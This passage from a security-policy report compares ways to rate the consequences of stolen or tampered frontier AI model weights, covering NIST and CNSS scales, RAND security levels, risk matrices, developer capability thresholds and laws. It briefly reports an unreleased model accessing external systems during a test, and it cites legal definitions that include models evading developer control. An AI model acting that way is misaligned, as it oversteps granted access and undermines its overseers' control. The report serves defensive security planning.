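National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, follow a different rule. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), uses the FIPS 199 scale but keeps the three ratings separate, in a form such as M-M-H. Its tables mark which of the three objectives each control serves, so an M-M-H system gets the high-level controls for availability and the moderate-level controls for confidentiality and integrity. CNSS's reason is that this allocates controls more specifically and leaves less to adjust later.

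CNSS also assumes more dangerous attackers in its baselines. It assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers with the resources for a long campaign) may already be inside the system.

Two of its rules would be useful to an AI developer. First, the owner of the information sets its impact rating, even if another organisation runs the system, so a cloud company that held a developer's weights would have to respect the developer's rating. Second, managers may not change a rating because they want more or less protection than it implies. They must instead adjust the controls and document a reason based on risk. A lack of resources is not an acceptable reason to remove a control.

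### Rating a frontier model's weights

Suppose a developer's best model is well ahead of any open-weight model and could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The developer runs it in several data centers and keeps good backups. A reviewer might rate the weights as follows.

| Objective | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | A thief could remove the safeguards and help someone cause deaths, and the developer could not recall the copy |
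| Integrity | High | Customers would go on using an altered model, which might put insecure code into hospitals or utilities |
| Availability | Moderate | Other data centers could restore most of the service, so the developer's work would suffer but continue |

In the notation of FIPS 199:

SC model weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

All three ratings are debatable. If people could already do the same harm with open-weight models, the case for a high confidentiality rating would depend on the developer's commercial loss. The availability rating would be too low if emergency services depended on the model and had no substitute.

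Under FIPS 200, the system is high-impact, so the developer would start from the high baseline of security controls. Under CNSSI 1253, the system is rated high for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability (H-H-M).

| Control | What it requires | NIST baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | People and programs get only the access they need | Moderate and high |
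| Protection of information at rest (SC-28) | Stored data, such as the weight file, stays secret and unaltered | Moderate and high |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Testers try to break in | High |
| Automated response to integrity violations (SI-7(5)) | The system reacts by itself when it detects an unauthorised change | High |
| Alternate site prepared for use (CP-7(4)) | A backup site is ready to take over essential work | High |
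| Prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | The organisation blocks, and tests for, unauthorised transfers of data out of the system | None |

Because of the second high water mark, FIPS 200 would require the developer to prepare a backup site to the high standard, even though availability is only moderate. CNSSI 1253 would require only moderate-level availability controls.

The last row shows a more serious problem. Even the high baseline omits exfiltration prevention, the control most directly aimed at stopping the copying of weights. NIST expects organisations to add controls for their own risks, so a careful developer would include it. But a reviewer could rate the weights correctly, apply the whole baseline and still leave it out.

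Lists written for AI address model weights more directly. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has a separate set of controls for them, including encrypting them in storage and in transit, restricting access by role, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices.

### Harm to other people

FIPS 199 defines impact by the effect on individuals and on an organisation's operations and assets. NIST tells reviewers to apply the definitions in the context of the national interest, but the definitions do not mention other organisations or the country. They fit model weights poorly because much of the loss may fall on the public.

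NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) lists a wider range of harms, including those to operations, assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Examples of national harm include incapacitating a critical infrastructure sector, losing continuity of government, damaging relations with other governments and reducing the country's ability to achieve its objectives. A company reviewer using this list would at least have to consider losses that don't appear in the company's accounts.

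The guide also rates specific threat events, as the federal facility standard does, and has five levels of impact:

| Impact | Score out of 100 | Score out of 10 | Expected adverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | A severe or catastrophic effect |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | A serious effect |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | A limited effect |
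| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | A negligible effect |

Stealing the model in the example would probably rate very high, since it could severely affect the developer, the victims of later attacks and the country. Stealing an older model with only commercial value might rate moderate or high. Both thefts could easily rate high for confidentiality under FIPS 199, so the extra "very high" level is useful.

NIST describes the scores as semi-quantitative, but they do little more than rank events by impact, like the 1-to-5 ratings in facility reviews.

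### Scales written or adapted for AI

*The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), the part on threats in the AI security guide by Hodgson and colleagues at RAND, scores each of six common kinds of attack separately for difficulty and consequence, and allows intermediate scores such as moderate-high. The guide also comes with a tool that recommends controls based on a user's answers.

| Score | Difficulty of the attack | Consequence if it succeeds |
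|---|---|---|
| Low | Little skill or money, with tools that are easy to get | No exposed data or changed behaviour, and minimal effect on users |
| Moderate | Technical expertise, many queries or much computing power, and some knowledge of the model | Some exposed data, limited or temporary misbehaviour, lost trust, possible damage to reputation |
| High | Advanced skills, deep access such as the weights, and ways around strong defences | Exposed personal or sensitive data, persistent misuse, broken regulations, loss of control, or further attacks made possible |

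These descriptions fit AI systems better than those in FIPS 199 because they cover misbehaving models as well as exposed data. They also include the possibility that one attack can lead to another. Needing access to the weights adds to an attack's difficulty on this scale, so some later attacks on the same model would be much easier for a thief who already has them, and a reviewer should not treat those attacks as independent of the theft.

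However, exposure of personal data is enough to earn the top consequence score, and many companies have had such a breach and stayed in business. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates attacks such as distillation low-moderate in difficulty and high in consequence, citing lost intellectual property, revenue and competitive advantage. Theft of the original weights would usually be worse, but it cannot score any higher. RAND's scale seems suited to a business deciding which attacks on its AI systems to take seriously, but it is less helpful to a developer comparing the theft of two of its own models.

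In version 2 of its AI cybersecurity tailoring guide, the US Defense Department (DoD, 2025) tells its organisations to categorise AI systems on the existing scale in CNSSI 1253, as they must for every other system. According to the guide, confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns, but availability also matters when troops need timely information. The guide does not prescribe a rating for AI systems or for weights, because the exact ratings depend on the system's mission and the information it handles.

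More usefully, the DoD guide recommends that teams evaluate what an AI system produces and consider whether it needs a different impact rating, at least each time an official reauthorises the system. AI developers have an even stronger reason to do this. If further training enables a model to find serious software flaws, the consequences of its theft rise, even though the weight file's size and server stay the same.

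NIST is preparing overlays, which are sets of controls adapted to a particular technology. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for systems that use predictive AI, such as those that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST assumes in the outline that AI systems are moderate-impact under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline. It asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it.

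A moderate rating seems reasonable for many predictive systems, but it would be too low for the weights in the worked example. The choice matters because NIST includes some relevant controls only in its high baseline. The outline partly compensates by proposing to add them individually, and its lists include penetration testing, automated response to integrity violations and prevention of exfiltration.

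NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a planned volume of control overlays for AI developers, which would link existing controls to the model artifacts that NIST has identified as critical for security. NIST planned to release the first draft volumes for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, but the January outline was still the latest draft on the project page as of October 20, 2026. That page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights among the components to protect. The new title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

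In the capabilities-based risk assessment from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, a reviewer considers how critical an AI system is, how autonomously it acts, what it has permission to access and how far damage could spread. This works well for an AI agent that can send payments or change a database, since an attacker who takes over the agent gains those permissions. A stolen weight file has no permissions on the developer's systems, and the model's autonomy depends on how the thief sets it up. For theft, only the system's criticality and the possible spread of damage help much in estimating the consequences.

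### Where the scales run out

Two losses that differ by a factor of a thousand can receive the same impact rating under FIPS 199, and the same is true under SP 800-30. Suppose the theft of one model would cause $2 billion in losses and the theft of another would cause $2 trillion. Both are major financial losses, so both rate high under FIPS 199. If each theft would have several severe effects, both rate very high under SP 800-30 and score 10.

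This ceiling is partly deliberate, because FIPS 199 ratings are used to choose among three baselines and a fourth rating would have no matching baseline. Three ratings are probably enough for most federal systems. A ministry's payroll records and a city's emergency dispatch system both need strong protection if a failure could be severe, and it may not matter much which failure would be worse.

If the high baseline is not sufficient, a developer cannot use a high rating to justify spending another $200 million on a more secure data center, because the same rating applies to assets that don't need one. Security levels written for model weights, such as RAND's SL1 to SL5, go further in describing protection, but a reviewer still needs a way to tell which models warrant the top levels.

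*RA-2 Security Categorization*, from NIST's catalogue of controls, lets an organisation divide its high-impact systems into low-high, moderate-high and high-high. A developer could put its older models in low-high and its most dangerous one in high-high, but it would have to choose the boundaries itself, and the scale would still end at high-high.

The weights in a formula can also span too narrow a range. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a project of the software security group OWASP, includes a factor for how important it is to limit harm to society. The factor is 0.5 for low, 1.0 for medium and 1.5 for high. This threefold range is small if the possible losses differ by a factor of a thousand.

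Idaho National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory, takes a different approach in a method for protecting power grids and other infrastructure, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The first phase, consequence prioritization, sets aside the question of how likely an attack is. The team identifies events that would seriously damage the organisation's mission, scores each one on several criteria and adds the weighted scores:

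Severity = α × area + β × duration + γ × attack breadth + δ × system integrity + ε × safety + ζ × cost

The Greek letters are weighting factors that the organisation chooses. Area is the extent of the effects, and attack breadth reflects how many systems the attack would affect and how hard they would be to restore. System integrity reflects how confident operators could be, after recovery, that the system was trustworthy again.

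The method is meant for physical infrastructure, but an AI developer could adapt it. The scores (0 to 5) and weights below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Month-long outage | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Duration | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Attack breadth | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| System integrity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 24 | 37 |

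The theft and the month-long outage could both rate high under FIPS 199, since the outage would stop one of the developer's primary functions. Their weighted totals differ, however. As the table shows, the outage costs the developer more, but the theft's effects last longer and endanger more people. A manager who disagrees with the result can challenge a particular score or weight.

However, each row still caps the score at 5. If a $2 billion cost scores 5, so does a $2 trillion cost. The developer can raise the boundaries, but smaller events then bunch together at the bottom unless the steps get much larger, for example with each step ten times the loss of the one before.

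Adding the scores can also rank an event too low if it is severe on only one criterion. With these weights, an event that scored 5 for safety and 0 for everything else would total 15, well below the outage, even if it meant thousands of deaths. A developer could address this with a rule that puts any event with the top safety score at the front of the list.

### Risk matrices

An impact rating usually goes into a risk matrix, a table that combines it with a rating for likelihood. NIST gives an example in SP 800-30, in which high and very high likelihood lead to the same risk ratings:

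| Impact | Risk if likelihood is very low | Risk if likelihood is low | Risk if likelihood is moderate | Risk if likelihood is high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

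Louis Anthony Cox, who objected to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence because the inputs can be correlated, also criticized risk matrices in a 2008 paper. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

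NIST's example matrix can produce such a reversal. Suppose a developer defines moderate impact as a loss of $10 million to $100 million and high impact as $100 million to $1 billion. It also reads NIST's likelihood scores as percentages, so that low is 5 to 20 percent and moderate is 21 to 79 percent. (NIST cautions that these are scores and not probabilities in the strict sense, though readers may well treat them as such.)

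| Event | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 75% (moderate) | $20 million (moderate) | Moderate | $15 million |
| Theft | 20% (low) | $900 million (high) | Low | $180 million |

The matrix ranks the outage above the theft, although the expected loss from the theft is 12 times as large. Different boundaries would correct this ranking, but the matrix would then misrank some other pair.

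Cox's most damaging finding is that a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. Attacks on model weights may well follow this pattern. Amateurs probably make many attempts that achieve nothing, while a successful theft by a leading state agency would be rare but could do far more harm than all the other attacks combined.

The ceiling on impact ratings makes this problem worse. A 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, and the same chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $200 billion. If both events rate very high for impact, the matrix above rates both as moderate risks.

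### The case for simple scales

Supporters of simple scales can accept these examples and still prefer the scales for practical reasons. An agency may have hundreds of systems, and a reviewer can rate one as low, moderate or high in a meeting. An estimate in dollars would need data on past losses, assumptions about the attacker and probably an outside expert. NIST lists cost, timeliness and ease of use among the important factors in applying risk assessments, and lets organisations decide how formal and detailed each assessment should be.

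NIST wrote FIPS 199 partly to give agencies a common framework for reporting consistently to Congress and the White House budget office. Shared terms help somewhat, but each agency still decides for itself what counts as a major loss. Two AI developers could therefore both follow the standard and give the same model different ratings.

The best argument for a simple scale is that a number can look more certain than it is. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the data, the method and the people who carry them out. Reviewers could differ by a factor of a thousand on the cost of a stolen model and still all rate the impact "high". That rating is enough to decide that the developer should encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and test its defences, and waiting for a better estimate would only delay those measures.

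A rating of "high" does not give a developer enough information to choose between a $20 million upgrade and a $200 million one, or to decide which of two highly rated models should go in the more secure building. A developer could therefore use a simple scale for all its systems and save numerical estimates for the few events that reach the top of the scale. For those events, a range as wide as $2 billion to $2 trillion would be more informative than the word "high", because it shows the possible size of the loss and the reviewer's uncertainty about it.

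## How do security frameworks for model weights treat consequences?

Security frameworks for model weights mostly describe how to stop a given class of attacker. They leave developers to decide which models are dangerous enough to need that protection. Developers usually decide with capability thresholds, which are easier to test than an estimate of harm but don't measure how much harm a theft would cause.

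### How RAND built its security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Six were national security officials, six were information security experts from industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two were specialists in insider threats.

The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and military takeover. They included a method if they found evidence of a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that were not public.

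The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, from 1 to 5. Each rating is the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. RAND used the ratings to assign each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, which means a rating above 1. Eight methods were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that only wants to stop criminals and insiders can skip the measures against them. RAND also adjusted the levels for other reasons, such as the need for several layers of defence.

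In this procedure, the harm a stolen model could do affects the ratings only slightly and indirectly, through whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of a method. Apart from that, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would get the same ratings as one that could not.

The ratings are not yearly probabilities either. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p:

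Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 percent. To estimate expected loss, a reviewer therefore also needs the number of attempts and the consequence of a successful one.

Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about never became public. State agencies also have the most computing power and staff to exploit a stolen model, so the probability of theft is least certain for some of the attackers who could do the most with the weights.

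### Which models need the protection?

RAND considered only models whose weights are critical to secure. It gave danger to public safety as one reason weights might be critical, but offered no test for this and called the assessment of large-scale societal risk "a nascent field". It suggested that developers might in future match security measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models not yet assessed.

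RAND had good reason to leave the question open. Several developers had already published policies that tied security to a model's risk, but according to RAND, these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND supplied those plans. Also, most of the measures needed to keep a foreign intelligence agency out of a data center are the same whatever the agency wants to steal, so security experts could work on them without first agreeing about the dangers of AI.

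The drawback is that each developer makes the most important judgment alone. RAND warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far outside the company, and that very flexible frameworks can leave companies with widely different ideas of what good security requires. RAND was writing about security measures, but companies could differ just as much over which models are dangerous.

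### Later frameworks

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns one security level into 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue. The controls address 31 highly feasible attack methods, and RAND designed them for a developer to put in place within six to 12 months. RAND describes the goal in terms of attackers, specifically organised cybercriminals and insiders. A developer can use the list to see what SL3 involves, but needs some other basis for deciding whether SL3 is enough for a particular model.

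In a 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the techniques developers use to build models, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack methods and define five levels of protection. The levels are explicitly conditional: they describe the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker. In the study's example, a developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

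The SL5 standard also leaves the choice of models to the developer. It protects "covered models", which are those that pass capability thresholds the developer sets. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main use they name is protecting an AI company that is close to fully automating its own research. Such a company's models would be valuable mostly for the research they do internally, and rival states would have strong reasons to steal them. This is an argument about consequences, but it includes no estimate of their size.

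The choice of covered models matters because SL5 is very restrictive. The weights sit in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and staff must move any large amount of data on encrypted physical media, so training a model across several sites might be infeasible. A developer would slow down much of its work if it covered too many models, but could leave a dangerous model with weaker protection if it covered too few.

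Thiergart and colleagues base the construction rules on US government requirements for rooms that hold classified information. Which rules apply depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. The task force behind the standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of choosing to. Facilities and specialised hardware take years to prepare, so a developer has to estimate the consequences of losing models it hasn't trained yet.

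RAND's design for secure inference data centers comes closer to specifying who needs the protection. RAND recommends these SL5 facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But the recommendation also reflects practical limits, since the facilities' restricted connectivity and fixed software would not suit a company serving millions of customers.

### How developers use capability thresholds

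A developer sets a threshold by choosing a harm it wants to prevent and describing an ability that would make the harm more likely. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer applies the security it promised.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the harm most explicitly. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm it threatens must be severe, new (nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools, such as those available in 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

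Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, describes a new security standard for misuse risks called Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

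The table shows OpenAI's thresholds from version 2 (April 2025), Google DeepMind's standard from version 3.1 (April 2026), and Anthropic's arrangement from version 2.2 (May 2025). Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026.

| Developer | Trigger | Harm it stands for | Security promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High: meaningfully helps novices make known biological or chemical threats | More frequent terror attacks with known agents | "High" security controls |
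| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Possibly millions of deaths | Not specified; development halts until it is |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Many more cyberattacks | "High" security controls |
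| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on such targets | Catastrophe caused by one actor hacking military or industrial systems | Not specified; development halts until it is |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High: is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | An early sign that AI research is speeding up | "High" security controls |
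| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical: fully automates AI research | New risks arise faster than people can control them | Not specified; development halts until it is |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous abilities that people could misuse | Severe harm from misuse | Security Level 2+ |
| Anthropic | Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Catastrophic use of such weapons | ASL-3 Security Standard, which did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state |

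Only one row gives even a rough number of deaths. The self-improvement rows are especially hard to convert into a loss because faster research is not itself a harm, and it could lead to many kinds of harm or to cures for diseases.

The security commitments mostly don't cover the strongest attackers. Google DeepMind's additions to SL2 are meant to defend against attackers up to roughly OC3, the class below state-backed groups.

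*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that OpenAI had not specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. Halting development is a serious commitment, but it does little against theft, because the weights already exist by the time a model is found to meet a Critical threshold. A thief can copy them whether or not the developer continues training.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated the post about its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to announce "tracked capability levels". According to the commentary on version 3.1, these start an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. This gives the company some time to improve its security before it needs the improvements.

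Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. The February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a response to two years of experience, introduced public Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. Its threshold for AI research caused confusion because it could be read as doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In May the company revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

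### Deaths and dollars in law

Some laws also define the harm that developers must guard against. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

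New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought it much closer to California's law. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must assess, without setting a numerical threshold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

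| Definition | People killed or seriously injured | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| EU Code, systemic risk | No number | No number |

An attack with a stolen model that killed 500 people and caused $20 billion in damage would be far above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Still, a company reviewer who used OpenAI's definition would be looking for much rarer harm than California's legislators had in mind.

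California's definition could also miss some harm from theft. Suppose a criminal gang steals a model and directs each step of a series of cyberattacks. The total damage might exceed $1 billion, but the attacks might not count, because people were supervising the model and no single incident caused enough damage.

The rules for reporting a theft differ even more. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the EU Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The European approach makes more sense for model weights, because a developer may never find out what a thief did with the copy.

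The EU Code also accounts for marginal harm. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This rule may be too simple for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, treats managing model theft as a separate objective because safeguards against misuse do little once a model is stolen. NIST therefore wants developers to consider both theft and the harm people could do with a model when they plan it. Like the EU Code, the guidance does not set a numerical threshold for deaths or financial losses.

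These rules have led developers to publish documents in a similar format. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, with a section on risk tiers. METR cautions that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match both sets of rules. The framework has risk tiers for the EU Code's four risks and covers security in a separate section.

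### The case for thresholds

A developer can test a model's abilities before anyone steals it, and others can repeat the tests. Direct evidence of harm from a theft may never become available, so supporters of thresholds can reasonably argue that a reviewer should use the evidence that exists.

Like a simple impact rating, a threshold doesn't require agreement about the exact size of the harm. The people who write it have to think about severity only once, when there is no commercial deadline, and the company can then apply the threshold to every new model.

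OpenAI's conditions show that a threshold can reflect a fair amount of thought about consequences. The requirement that the harm be new is a rough test for marginal harm. The requirement that it be immediate or impossible to remedy fits stolen weights well, because the developer can't get them back.

Thresholds can also lead to action. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. The threshold wasn't the only reason OpenAI acted, since an unreleased model had also accessed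 external systems during a test, but OpenAI did not have to wait for an estimate of the harm a stolen copy of Astra could cause.

### The case against thresholds

Critics can reply that harm depends on more than a model's abilities. The result of a threshold test is the same whether a spy agency keeps a stolen model to itself or a criminal group publishes it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. A thief can remove many of those safeguards, so theft could increase the risk from one model much more than from another with the same abilities.

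The comparison with existing tools can also become outdated. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. If an open-weight model can now give the same help, a closed model would still cross the threshold, even though stealing it would add little harm. The framework's section on marginal risk lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without similar protection. This makes the threshold more sensible, but it requires the judgment about consequences that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

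The tests are not fully objective. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable models, instead of relying only on whether they passed the threshold.

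By November, Anthropic had decided it met the current version of that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing in which the company bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about the company's research. However, a security reviewer can't tell from the decision which weights need more protection.

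Some serious losses involve models below every threshold. An attacker could alter a fairly ordinary model that hospitals use, or steal one that is very valuable commercially but wouldn't help a terrorist. A developer that reviewed only the models above its thresholds would miss both risks.

The most important objection to a threshold is that it doesn't show how much protection is enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights, and set up highly restricted computing clusters. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay may well have been right, but Anthropic could not have used a threshold to decide whether to wait three weeks,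 six weeks or a year.

A simple calculation shows what is missing. Suppose a security upgrade costs $200 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. Take $200 billion as the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and let q be the chance that a theft leads to harm of that size that would not have happened otherwise. Counting only that harm, the upgrade is worth its cost if:

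0.06 × q × $200 billion > $200 million

This is true if q is more than about 1.7 percent. The $200 billion comes from the definition of severe harm, and a security team can estimate the 6-point reduction in the chance of theft, but passing a capability test does not give a value for q. Two reviewers who agree that the model has crossed the threshold could still disagree about whether to buy the upgrade if one thinks q is 0.1 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent.

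## How does a compromise of model weights lead to harm?

The likelihood that a theft causes severe harm depends on what happens after someone obtains the weights, and a capability test doesn't measure that. A reviewer can estimate this likelihood in steps: who gets a copy, whether they can run it, how many copies they can run at once, which safeguards no longer apply, what they use the model for, and what harm results.

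### The steps from a copy to harm

Stolen weights may spread beyond their first holder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible users of open weights into four groups, which also describe the possible holders of stolen weights. Ordinary users run what they find online, skilled individuals can adapt a model on a single server, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result to ordinary users who couldn't have done it themselves, so a reviewer also has to estimate how likely the first holder is to share the model.

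Running a leading model takes more hardware than a good computer has. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fill about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the makers of one common program for running models call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration of 64 or more AI chips and says most holders of the weights can't run the model. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes such models and has an interest in that conclusion, but the hardware figures support it. A thief could rent the chips, but the rental company might then have records of the use.

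The number of chips also limits how many copies can run at once:

Running copies = chips available ÷ chips needed per copy

For a model the size of Kimi K3, a gang with 64 suitable chips could run between one and eight copies, depending on the configuration. A state agency with 80,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 10,000 copies. Each copy can serve many requests, so these figures indicate the scale of an operation more than its exact output. Scale matters a great deal for fraud and hacking, where more copies mean more attempts, but less for help with a biological weapon, which might take only one copy and a few weeks.

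The fourth step is the loss of safeguards. Refusal training is the only one that stays in the weights, and it offers little protection. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

Losing safeguards matters most for models whose safeguards were preventing the most harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief would get those models without the added safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

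The last two steps depend on the holder's aims and on whatever else an attack requires. NTIA's *Appendix*, a template for monitoring the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon, uses two factors to show this. They are how much training a person would still need, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and where they could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If an average adult could make the weapon but only with heavily regulated materials, the template's example grid suggests doing nothing. If local shops sell the materials, the options include restricting the weights or the materials. NTIA offers the grid only as an illustration, but it shows why two models that give the same help could lead to very different amounts of harm.

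### Marginal harm as a formula

For one holder and one kind of misuse, a reviewer can combine the steps like this:

M = r × (N₁ × s₁ × L₁ − N₀ × s₀ × L₀)

- M is the marginal harm over a chosen period, such as a year.
- r is the chance that the holder can run the model.
- N is the number of harmful attempts the holder makes in that period.
- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- L is the average loss from a successful attempt.
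- The subscript 1 means "with the stolen weights". The subscript 0 means "without them", when the same people would use open-weight models, accounts on closed models, or no AI at all.

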